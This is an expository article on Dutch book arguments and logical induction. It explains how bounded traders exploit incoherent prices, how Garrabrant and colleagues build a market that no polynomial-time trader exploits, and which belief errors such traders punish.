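# When Bounded Traders Can Exploit Logical Inductors and Other Belief Aggregators

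## What does it mean to exploit a set of beliefs?

In probability theory, to exploit a set of beliefs is to take money from the believer through bets that those beliefs make acceptable. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced the idea in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Their argument suits an ideal reasoner who already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Work since 2016 has studied reasoners and opponents who both have limited computing time, to determine which bettors can win without limit against a given system of beliefs and how much computation they need. Related work studies exploitation through choices, where an agent loses by trusting policies that yield less reward than promised.

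### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at a person's stated odds, that together lose that person money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone believes a sentence S to degree 0.51 and also believes its negation to degree 0.51. On the usual reading of degrees of belief, this person will pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if S is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if S is false. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets, they pay $1.02 and get back exactly $1, losing two cents whether or not S is true.

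If the two degrees of belief had been 0.49, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them. De Finetti built this freedom into his set-up of 1931, which Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*, translates and puts into modern notation. There the person whose beliefs are on trial keeps the betting shop. He quotes a price $p(A)$ for each event $A$ and must accept any bet at that price, in either direction. De Finetti's reason was that a single bet might reflect someone's taste for risk as much as their confidence, whereas a shopkeeper who has to take all comers cannot indulge such tastes. If customers choose events $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and stakes $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, positive or negative, the shop's takings in outcome $\omega$ are

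$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \bigl(p(A_i) - 1_{A_i}(\omega)\bigr),$$

where $1_{A}(\omega)$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 if it does not. The prices are coherent if no finite choice of events and stakes makes this sum at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ in every outcome. (A sure gain for the shop turns into a sure loss when every stake changes sign, so the condition excludes both.)

By de Finetti's theorem, prices are coherent exactly when they are probabilities, meaning that they are never negative, equal 1 for an event that must happen, and are additive for events that exclude each other. If prices break one of these laws, one can build a book against them, much like the pair of tickets on S and not-S. Conversely, if the prices $p$ are probabilities, every bet has expected value zero under $p$. The sum of the bets then also has expected value zero, so it cannot exceed $\varepsilon$ in every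 outcome.

Philosophers accept the theorem but dispute what it shows about rationality. A person with incoherent beliefs can decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The same prices that permit a sure loss also permit a sure gain if the bets run the other way. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the lost money matters mainly as a symptom. The later theory is easiest to read the same way, since no one expects its reasoners to take real bets.

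### Why coherence demands logical omniscience

The words "whatever happens" make coherence difficult for real reasoners, because coherence requires a price of $1 for every tautology, however long or obscure. If someone prices a tautology at 90 cents, a bookmaker can buy the ticket and collect a dollar without risk. The requirement becomes much harder to meet when it also covers the theorems of arithmetic.

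Safety against every Dutch book requires logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, and under the laws of probability a reasoner must be at least as confident of a consequence as of what implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Someone who has not computed the digit may sensibly price the claim at 10 cents, but anyone who has computed it can then make a Dutch book against them. The paper credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

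A reasoner cannot close every gap in its beliefs by working harder. No mechanical procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. So every reasoner, human or computer, has gaps that someone could find.

It also seems wrong to call such gaps irrational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and uses one to check whether Peirce's Law, $((p \to q) \to p) \to p$, is a tautology. It is, but the student starts out unsure and grows more confident with each of the four rows. This looks like exemplary reasoning, yet the Dutch book argument implies that the student is irrational at every stage before certainty.

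Pettigrew's remedy, which develops a 1967 proposal by Ian Hacking, is to say that a set of bets discredits someone only if it loses in every world that person has not yet ruled out, by observation or by reasoning. The student has not yet ruled out the (impossible) worlds where Peirce's Law fails, so a bet against the law is not a sure loss by this standard.

Another remedy is to limit the opponent. Incoherent odds may do no harm in practice if making a Dutch book against them would require knowing some very complicated logical truth, a point the encyclopedia credits to Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara. Even recognising a Dutch book can be computationally hard. A reader's comment on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a proof. Take $n$ clauses, each of the form "p and not-q and r", and let each ticket cost 1 and pay $n+1$ if its clause is true. Buying all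 the tickets costs $n$, so the buyer profits if even one clause is true. The seller is therefore sure to lose exactly when at least one clause is true under every assignment of truth values to the variables. Checking this is as hard as showing that a 3SAT formula has no solution, and no one knows a fast general method for doing that.

*Logical Induction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses both remedies. It requires safety only against a fixed class of traders with bounded computing time, and it scores their bets by the worlds that nobody has yet refuted. Making this precise takes eight definitions, each fairly simple.

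### Shares, markets, worlds and traders

A **share** of a logical sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The price of a share is between 0 and 1 dollar, and a price of 75 cents represents a 75 percent belief in φ.

A **market** is a computable sequence of daily price lists $\overline{\mathbb{P}} = (\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \dots)$, where $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ is the price of φ on day $n$. The prices represent the beliefs of a single reasoner who revises them daily. We can picture this reasoner as de Finetti's shopkeeper, who must buy or sell any quantity at the listed price. Despite the name, a market's prices need not come from trading between buyers and sellers.

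A **deductive process** is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains the sentences that count as proved by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is slow, and the reasoner's job is to anticipate which sentences it will include.

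A **plausible world** on day $n$ is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that obeys Boolean logic and makes every sentence in $D_n$ true. Garrabrant and colleagues write $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the set of these worlds. Boolean logic requires "φ and ψ" to be true exactly when both parts are, but it treats "1+1=2" as an atom with no internal structure, so a world where 1+1 is not 2 stays plausible until the sentences in $D_n$ rule it out. Plausible worlds resemble Hacking's worlds, except that only proof can rule one out.

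A **trader** is a rule that each day turns the history of prices, including that day's, into buy and sell orders. If $\xi_i$ is the number of shares of $\phi_i$ that it buys on day $n$ (a negative number means that it sells), its trade is

$$T_n = \sum_i \xi_i \bigl(\phi_i - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_i)\bigr),$$

which records both the shares and the cash that they cost. The quantities $\xi_i$ must vary continuously with the prices, so that prices which themselves respond to the traders can settle.

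A trader is **efficiently computable** if some program, given $n$, writes out the trader's rule for day $n$ in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in $n$. The number of steps allowed can therefore grow each day. A limit of $n^2$, for example, allows 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit on the traders would give logical inductors that are, in their word, "dumber", but quicker to run.

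**Net worth** is what the trader's cash and shares add up to in a particular world $\mathbb{W}$ after $n$ days of trading:

$$\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Bigr).$$

One of their sample trades shows how much a trader's net worth can depend on the world. Suppose that "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, and sells three of the second and one of the third. Its outlay is 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars. In a world where 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture are both true, the four shares bring in 4 dollars and the trader owes 1 dollar on Goldbach, so its net worth is 0.53 dollars. If 1+1=2 is true but Goldbach's conjecture is false, its net worth is 1.53 dollars. But in a world where 1+1 is not 2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the four shares are worthless, the trader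 owes 4 dollars on what it sold, and its net worth is −6.47 dollars. That last world still counts as plausible early on, before the deductive process has proved elementary sums.

### Exploitation

A trader **exploits** a market, relative to a deductive process, if the set of all its plausible net worths,

$$\Bigl\{\, \mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Bigr) \;\Bigm|\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Bigr\},$$

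is bounded below but not bounded above. The set runs over every day and over every world plausible on that day. In the plainer words of Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the possible values of the trader's holdings are "unboundedly high over time, without being unboundedly low".

In the simplest case, the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Let $t$ be the day on which the deductive process proves the sentence. If the sentence is still unproved after 10 days, the trader's net worth is −5 dollars in plausible worlds where the sentence is false and +5 dollars in those where it is true. The trader can lose at most 50 cents for each day before $t$, or $0.5(t-1)$ dollars. From day $t$ on, only worlds where 1+1=2 remain plausible, and after $n$ days of buying the trader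 is worth $0.5n$ dollars in all of them. The trader exploits the market because its net worth is bounded below but grows without limit. It needs no mathematical ability to do this and can start buying before the sentence is proved.

The other example involves two sentences, φ and ψ, that Peano arithmetic never settles. It proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence separately, and it cannot refute either one, because refuting one would prove the other. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. At first there may be plausible worlds where both sentences are false and the trader loses the 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, those worlds are no longer plausible. In each remaining world, at least one set of 10 shares is worth 10 dollars, so the trader is at least 5 dollars up, and 15 dollars up if both sentences are true.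 If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market.

No theorem ever turns any of these shares into a dollar, so a definition that counted only realised winnings would miss the reasoner's error, which lies in the relation between two prices. For example, if ψ is the negation of φ, the reasoner is selling for 50 cents a pair of shares that must together be worth a dollar.

Exploitation is similar to a Dutch book but has different requirements. A Dutch book must make a profit in every possible outcome, however small. An exploiting trader may lose money in some worlds, as long as its losses never pass a fixed limit, but the most it could win in any plausible world must grow without bound.

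### The logical induction criterion

The central definition in *Logical Induction* is the **logical induction criterion**, which a market satisfies relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. A market that satisfies the criterion is a **logical inductor**, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

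The criterion forbids only unlimited profit. Suppose, in the first example, that the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents for the first thousand days, well past the proof, and then rises permanently to a dollar. The trader has made 500 dollars. Every share it buys after that costs what it is worth, so its net worth stays at 500 dollars and it has not exploited the market. If the price had risen after a million days instead, the trader would have made 500,000 dollars and still not have exploited the market. The definition sets no common limit on winnings and no deadline for correcting a mistake.

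A person who believes S and its negation to degree 0.51 each fails de Finetti's standard as soon as they post those prices. A logical inductor may post the same prices for any finite number of days. If it posted them forever, a trader could sell one share of each sentence every day and make two cents each time, whether or not S is true, so the trader's profit would grow without limit.

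## How can a market be built that no polynomial-time trader exploits?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that computes one. Each day the algorithm must set prices without letting any efficiently computable trader exploit the market. There are infinitely many such traders, and nobody can tell in advance which ones trade well. The algorithm has the advantage of moving last. A trader's order for the day is a function from prices to quantities, and the algorithm receives that function before it sets the prices.

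The construction uses three subroutines. MarketMaker finds prices at which one given trader gains almost nothing. TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, so that MarketMaker only has to set prices against a single trader. Budgeter limits each trader's losses before they are combined, since otherwise the losses of bad traders could offset the gains of good ones.

### Prices that defeat one known trader

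Suppose a trader deals in a single sentence φ. At price $p$ it orders $\xi(p)$ shares, where $\xi$ is continuous and negative orders are sales. The trade gains $\xi(p)(1-p)$ if φ is true and $-\xi(p)\,p$ if φ is false. Some price always makes both of these zero or less. If $\xi$ is zero at some price, that price works because the trader orders nothing. If $\xi$ is never zero, continuity gives it the same sign at every price. If the trader always buys, a price of one dollar works because a share never pays more than that. If it always sells, a price of zero works because it receives nothing for its shares.

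With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, so the prices have to be found together. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with a price-adjustment map called fix. Let $\mathbb{V}$ be a candidate list of today's prices, and let $T_n(\mathbb{V})[\phi]$ be the number of shares of φ that the trader would order at those prices, given the price history. Then

$$\mathrm{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\phi) = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ \mathbb{V}(\phi) + T_n(\mathbb{V})[\phi])\bigr).$$

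The map raises the price of anything the trader would buy, lowers the price of anything it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price, as the map does, makes no economic sense, but all that matters is the map's fixed points, which are the price lists it leaves unchanged.

A trader who buys $\xi(p) = 10(0.7 - p)$ shares of φ at price $p$ trades as if φ were worth 70 cents, buying one share at 60 cents and selling one at 80 cents. The map $p + \xi(p) = 7 - 9p$, with values clipped to $[0, 1]$, has only one fixed point, $p = 0.7$, where the trader orders nothing. Applying the map repeatedly from 0 does not find this price. The first step gives 7, which is clipped to 1, and the next gives −2, which is clipped to 0, so the price alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

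A trader using $\xi(p) = 2 - p$ buys at least one share at any price. Since $p + \xi(p)$ is always 2, the map sends every price to 1. At that price the trader buys one share for a dollar, breaking even if φ is true and losing the dollar if φ is false.

Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a fixed point in general. It applies to any continuous map from a cube, of any finite dimension, into itself. The possible price lists for $k$ sentences form a $k$-dimensional cube, and fix is continuous because the trader's orders are. At a fixed point $\mathbb{V}$, any sentence that the trader buys must have price 1, or the map would have raised it. Any sentence that it sells must have price 0. The value of the whole trade in a world $\mathbb{W}$ is

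$$\sum_{\phi} T_n(\mathbb{V})[\phi]\,\bigl(\mathbb{W}(\phi) - \mathbb{V}(\phi)\bigr),$$

and every term is now zero or negative. The trade cannot gain in any world at all, including worlds that violate Boolean logic. So MarketMaker needs no information about logic or arithmetic to do its job.

The argument fails when orders are discontinuous in price. If a trader buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one share at any price of 0.5 or above, the map sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it has no fixed point.

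The idea predates logical induction. The 2005 paper *Defensive forecasting* proved a version of it for a single yes-or-no event in each round. A bettor called Skeptic first announces a continuous betting strategy. Forecaster can then always choose a probability that keeps Skeptic's capital from growing, whether or not the event happens.

### From a fixed point to a computation

Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a method for finding it. The fixed point may also have irrational coordinates, while a market's prices must be rational. On day $n$, MarketMaker therefore searches for rational prices at which the trade gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Such prices exist because the largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so every price list close enough to that point meets the condition, and some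 of those lists are rational.

To find one, MarketMaker tries every finite list of rational prices in turn, stopping at the first that passes. Each check takes finite time because a trade in $k$ sentences depends on only $2^k$ combinations of truth values. The search is very slow, but the proof only requires that it ends.

For the trader that values φ at 70 cents, the tolerance on day 1 is 50 cents, so any price between about 58 and 76 cents passes. By day 10 the tolerance is about a tenth of a cent, so the price must lie between roughly 69.97 and 70.01 cents.

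The tolerances add up to less than a dollar, since

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots + 2^{-n} < 1.$$

A trader that faces MarketMaker alone is therefore never worth more than a dollar in any world, so it cannot exploit the market. Sentences that the trader does not trade get a price of 0, which keeps each day's list finite. This can leave a theorem priced at 0, but no trader profits from the error until it places an order for that theorem.

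### Why the traders need budgets

A logical inductor has to withstand all efficiently computable traders at once. Adding up their orders and running MarketMaker on the total is not enough. Suppose one trader buys a share of "1+1=2" every day at any price, and another sells one every day at any price. Their total order is zero, so MarketMaker accepts any price, even 50 cents forever. At that price the buyer exploits the market, but the seller's losses grow just as fast and cancel the buyer's gains in the total.

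Budgeter removes this problem. Its inputs are a trader and a budget of $b$ dollars, and its output is a modified trader whose net worth never falls below $-b$ in any plausible world. On day $n$ it first checks the original trader's record. If the trader's net worth had reached $-b$ or less in some world that was plausible on an earlier day, Budgeter cancels the order. Otherwise it compares two amounts in each plausible world $\mathbb{W}$: the loss $L(\mathbb{W})$ that today's order would bring there, and the money $R(\mathbb{W})$ that the trader has left there, which is $b$ plus its net worth before today. It then multiplies the order by

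$$\min_{\mathbb{W}}\ \frac{1}{\max\bigl(1,\ L(\mathbb{W})/R(\mathbb{W})\bigr)},$$

where the minimum runs over all the worlds plausible on day $n$. For example, if a trader with a budget of 5 dollars is already down 3 dollars in some plausible world, it has 2 dollars left in that world. An order that would lose another 4 dollars there gives a ratio of 2, so Budgeter halves it. An order that would lose only $1.50 goes through unchanged, unless some other plausible world requires a cut.

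Under these two rules, Budgeter cuts a trader's order at most once. It makes the cut only when the full order would have taken the trader below $-b$. From the day after the cut, it cancels all of the trader's orders, even if the deductive process soon refutes the world in which the trader ran out of money.

If each trader had only one budget, it could be stopped before its bets paid off. Suppose that "1+1=2" costs 50 cents and the deductive process proves it on the buyer's eighth day of trading. After seven days, the buyer is worth −$3.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false. Copies of the buyer with budgets of 1, 2 or 3 dollars have already stopped, while a copy with 4 dollars survives and earns 50 cents a day from then on. If the price stays at 50 cents, every copy of the seller eventually runs out of money, however large its budget, because it now loses 50 cents a day in every plausible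 world, so the seller's orders can no longer cancel the buyer's forever.

Nobody knows in advance how long a proof will take, so no fixed budget is large enough for every good trader. But by definition, a trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses. A copy with a budget above that limit places the same orders, so it exploits the market too. The merger therefore includes a copy of every trader at every whole-dollar budget.

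Budgeter is also the only one of the three subroutines that uses the deductive process, so proofs affect prices by determining which traders still have money to bet with.

### One firm for all the traders

Merging the traders requires a list of them, and no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard workaround of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and running each program on input $n$ for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. A program that has not produced a valid trading rule by then makes no trades on day $n$. The resulting list contains only efficiently computable traders, and it includes all of them because each is paired somewhere with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

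TradingFirm admits trader $k$ on day $k$ and ignores anything it would have ordered earlier. Write $S^k$ for trader $k$ with those early orders removed. On day $n$ the firm's order is

$$F_n = \sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\ \mathrm{Budgeter}_n(b, S^k).$$

The copy of trader 1 with a one-dollar budget has weight 1/4, and the weight halves with each step down the list of traders and each extra dollar of budget.

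A computer can evaluate this infinite sum because it reduces to a finite one. Only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$, and a computable number $C_n$ exceeds the most that any of them could have lost so far. All copies of trader $k$ with budgets above $C_n$ therefore place the same order, and their weights add up to $2^{-k-C_n}$. The resulting finite sum is still a continuous function of the day's prices.

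On day $n$ of the complete algorithm, TradingFirm uses past prices to compute its order as a function of that day's prices. MarketMaker then searches for prices at which that order gains at most $2^{-n}$. TradingFirm need not run in polynomial time, because MarketMaker's guarantee covers any trader whose orders MarketMaker can compute.

To see why this protects against every trader, suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It has a place $k$ in the list. Removing its orders before day $k$ changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market, and so does one of its budgeted copies, with budget $b$ say. The firm holds a fraction $2^{-k-b}$ of that copy's trades. Every other copy, with place $k'$ and budget $b'$, can lose at most $b'$ dollars, so their combined loss to the firm is at most

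$$\sum_{k' \ge 1} 2^{-k'} \sum_{b' \ge 1} b'\, 2^{-b'} = 1 \times 2 = 2$$

dollars. If the copy's net worth is $w$ in some plausible world, the firm's net worth there is at least $2^{-k-b} w - 2$. As $w$ grows without limit, so does the firm's net worth. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's net worth below one dollar for ever. No such trader can exist, and the market is a logical inductor.

Very little of this argument depends on polynomial time or logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) extends it to predicting a sequence of observations, with a forecaster in place of the market and gamblers in place of traders. It proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, a single forecaster can prevent every gambler with a finite budget from making an infinite profit. The collection must be countable because positive weights, such as $2^{-k}$, can have a finite sum only over a countable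 collection.

### How much one trader can win

The same inequalities give a limit on each trader's profit. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their lemmas. The firm's net worth never exceeds 1, so

$$2^{-k-b}\, w - 2 \le 1, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w \le 3 \cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

For the tenth trader in the list with a budget of one dollar, this comes to $3 \cdot 2^{11} = 6{,}144$ dollars. The firm holds 1/2,048 of that trader's position, so a gain of 6,144 dollars adds 3 dollars to the firm. The other members' losses can offset at most 2 of those dollars, and MarketMaker limits the firm's net gain to at most 1 dollar.

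| Place in list ($k$) | Budget ($b$) | Fraction held by the firm | Most it can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1/4 | $12 |
| 10 | $1 | 1/2,048 | $6,144 |
| 10 | $5 | 1/32,768 | $98,304 |
| 20 | $1 | 1/2,097,152 | $6,291,456 |

The limit covers trading from day $k$ onwards. It applies to both the original trader and the budgeted copy, provided that the original's net worth since admission always stays above $-b$ in plausible worlds. If that net worth drops to $-b$ or below, the relevant limit is the higher one given by a copy with a larger budget.

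These limits are finite but can be very large. If the buyer of "1+1=2" is in tenth place and needs the four-dollar budget to survive until the proof, it can gain at most 49,152 dollars. At a profit of 50 cents a day, that limit alone would allow the price to stay at 50 cents for 98,304 days. The true figure may be far lower, because the calculation assumes that the rest of the firm loses everything it can.

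The order of the list is arbitrary, so someone worried about a particular trader could put it first and reduce its limit to 12 dollars with a one-dollar budget. But the list is infinite and the limit doubles with each later place, so the algorithm limits every trader without setting a single limit that covers them all.

### Wentworth's converse

This construction produces one family of logical inductors, and others that work quite differently might also satisfy the criterion. In a 2019 post, *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, John Wentworth argued that every logical inductor can be represented as a similar market. Given any prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits, he describes a market that contains every polynomial-time trader and produces the same prices.

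He begins with one trader $T$ and a given sequence of prices. In a market between traders, each purchase needs a matching sale, so the rest of the market, which he treats as one trader $M$, must take the opposite side of every order. He therefore sets $M = -T$. Their orders cancel, and the market clears at the given prices.

The trader $M = -T$ balances the orders at any prices, including exploitable ones, so ruling out exploitation also requires both traders to have finite budgets. $M$ does worst in exactly the worlds where $T$ does best. If $T$ exploits the prices, its best-case gain grows without limit, so $M$ eventually exhausts any budget and can no longer match $T$'s orders. If $T$ does not exploit the prices, a budgeted copy of $T$ has limited gains, and $M$ needs only a budget larger than that limit.

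The buyer of "1+1=2" illustrates both cases. If the price rises to a dollar after a thousand days, the buyer's gain stops at 500 dollars, and a seller with 501 dollars can match every purchase. If the price stays at 50 cents forever, the seller loses 50 cents a day in every world that remains plausible. A seller with 501 dollars runs out of money after about a thousand days, and one with a million dollars after about two million days. After that, the buyer's orders have no match at 50 cents.

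It matters that $T$ has a budget too, because a trader with unlimited possible gains still fails to exploit a market if its possible losses are also unlimited. A trader making the opposite trades could then lose without limit as well, so no finite budget would be enough to match it. Once Budgeter has capped $T$'s losses, $T$'s failure to exploit the market implies that its gains are limited.

Wentworth extends the argument to all polynomial-time traders by adding up their budgeted orders and letting $M$ take the other side of the total. He says that this works for infinitely many traders as long as their budgets have a finite sum. That step needs more care, because a finite total budget limits what the traders can lose together, whereas $M$'s losses depend on what they can win together. Each trader's winnings have a limit, but these limits could grow from one trader to the next faster than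 fixed weights such as $2^{-k}$ shrink. Choosing the weights to suit the prices repairs the argument. If copy number $j$ can gain at most $g_j$ dollars, a weight of $2^{-j}/(1+g_j)$ keeps the total gain below one dollar. Such weights always exist, but they may not be computable.

Even the repaired result explains less about how a logical inductor works than the word "market" may suggest. A trader defined to place the exact opposite of everyone else's combined orders clears the market at every price, so the orders alone do not explain why the market settles on one price rather than another. Wentworth acknowledges that the choice of $M$ leaves "a huge degree of freedom". He also notes that the theorem is about the prices a logical inductor produces, and a program could compute the same prices without simulating any traders.

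A reader's comment on the post points out that the original construction has no trader in the role of $M$. It has one "supertrader", the firm, and a market maker whose prices the firm cannot exploit. MarketMaker only searches for prices and has no budget or holdings of its own. No other trader has to take the opposite side of the firm's orders, even when the firm buys shares at or near a dollar. The commenter adds that the opposite of a polynomial-time trader is also a polynomial-time trader, so the firm already contains both. Their orders need not cancel, however, because the two appear at different places in the list and have different weights.

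*Market Logic I*, a later post, sketches a variant in which the traders do balance one another. It uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that can send a point to a set of points. The market maker bears no risk, since any money one trader wins comes from another. The price depends on how much money each side has. In the post's example, Alice has 70 cents to spend on a good that will be worth at most a dollar, and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents, sells Alice one share, and passes her 70 cents to Bob. Bob takes on the matching debt of one share and now holds exactly the dollar needed to cover it. If the price later falls to 50 cents, Bob gains the 20 cents that Alice loses.

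## Which errors in belief can a polynomial-time trader punish?

The logical induction criterion is defined without reference to truth or the laws of probability, yet Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from it, always by the same method. They suppose that a market lacks the property and describe a trader that would exploit it. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so a logical inductor must have the property. Each time, they have to show that the trader's losses are bounded and its gains are unbounded, and bounding the losses is often harder.

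The traders below change their orders abruptly when a price crosses a threshold, which makes their strategies easy to follow. The full proofs make these changes gradual, so that orders vary continuously with prices.

### Prices that never settle

If the price of φ swings between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader can repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60.

| Price | Action | Cash | Net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
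|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | buy | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| $0.60 | sell | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $0.40 | buy | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| $0.60 | sell | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| $0.40 | buy | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.60 | sell | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The trader earns 20 cents per cycle and is never more than 40 cents down. After $n$ cycles it has $0.2n$ dollars in cash, whether φ is true, false or impossible to settle, so it exploits the market.

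If a price has no limit, there are numbers $p$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ such that it falls below $p - \varepsilon$ infinitely often and rises above $p + \varepsilon$ infinitely often. A trader who buys at the low price and sells at the high one earns at least $2\varepsilon$ per cycle. Every price in a logical inductor therefore converges to a limit, written $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)$.

The trader must not hold too many shares at once. Suppose it bought 10 shares at 40 cents and sold them at 60, then did the same with 100 shares, 1,000, and so on. The first two batches earn $22, but buying the third costs $400, so until the trader sells, it is $378 down in any world where φ is false. After buying the fourth, it is $3,778 down in such a world. Every batch makes a profit once sold, but the possible losses grow without limit, so this trader does not exploit the market.

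### Prices that contradict a proof or one another

Prices could converge to unreasonable values. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with a theory if they meet three conditions. Theorems must have price 1, refutable sentences must have price 0, and the price of "φ or ψ" must equal the price of φ plus the price of ψ when the theory proves that they cannot both be true. A simple trader enforces each condition in the limit.

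If the price of a theorem settles below a dollar, a trader can profit by buying a share every day. To avoid all risk, it waits to start until some day $s$, by which time the theorem is in the deductive process and its price is close to the limit. If the price of a refutable sentence settles above zero, a trader can profit in the same way by selling a share every day.

$s$ is a constant in the trader's program, and the class of efficient traders includes one for every possible value of $s$. The market is exploitable if any one of them succeeds, so nobody needs to know which value is right.

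For the third condition, suppose φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 cents, and "φ or ψ" at 60 cents. The trader sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. At most one of φ and ψ is true in any plausible world, so the share it bought always covers what it owes on the two it sold, and it keeps 10 cents. If "φ or ψ" cost 80 cents, the opposite trade would also earn 10 cents.

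### Theorems that stay underpriced until their proofs arrive

If a polynomial-time program lists theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, then a logical inductor's price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this **provability induction**. It is a stronger requirement than pricing every theorem correctly in the limit, which a reasoner could do by pricing all sentences at 0 and raising each one to 1 when it finds a proof.

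*Logical Induction* gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory cannot prove this for all inputs at once. The sentence "on input $n$ the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write but can take enormously long to check. The market must still learn to price the $n$th such sentence close to a dollar by day $n$.

Suppose instead that a share of $\phi_n$ costs 80 cents or less on day $n$ for infinitely many $n$. A trader buys one such share, holds it until $\phi_n$ is proved, and then buys the next one available at that price. Its net loss never exceeds 80 cents, and it gains at least 20 cents from each proof.

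The trader has to wait for each proof, because even good investments can ruin a trader that makes them too quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends a dollar every day on something it will sell for two dollars, but what it buys on day $n$ sells only on day $4n$. By day $n$ it has spent $n$ dollars and collected about $n/2$, so its debt grows forever.

Checking whether a proof has arrived may take longer than the trader's time limit. The trader therefore works on the check for a limited number of steps each day and treats a share as unsettled until the check succeeds. This delays its profits without reducing them.

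The profits can come very slowly. If the proof of $\phi_n$ arrives on day $10^n$, a share bought on day 1 settles on day 10, the next on day $10^{10}$, and the one after that on day $10^{10^{10}}$. The trader still exploits the market, because the definition of exploitation sets no deadline for profits. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to make the proof easy, and they note that a cleverer one would profit sooner.

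The same approach works for relations between sentences. Suppose that on day $n$ the market prices the possible outputs 0, 1 and 2 for input $n$ at 50, 40 and 25 cents. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.15. Until the deductive process settles the output, there may be plausible worlds where all three sentences are true and the trader is down $1.85. Once it is settled, the trader owes exactly $1 and keeps 15 cents. If such mispricing continued, the trader could repeat this without limit, so the sum of the three prices must approach $1, even while the market cannot predict which output is right. The result extends to any linear relation between truth values that an efficient program can list. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices must approach $3.

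### Systematic bias and wrong frequencies

Suppose a market prices a sequence of sentences at 60 cents on average, but 70 percent of them are true. Any single share may lose money, so a trader has to profit from the average.

To measure this kind of error, let $\theta_i$ be 1 if the theory proves $\phi_i$ and 0 if it refutes it, and define

$$\mathrm{Bias}_n = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\bigl(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) - \theta_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}.$$

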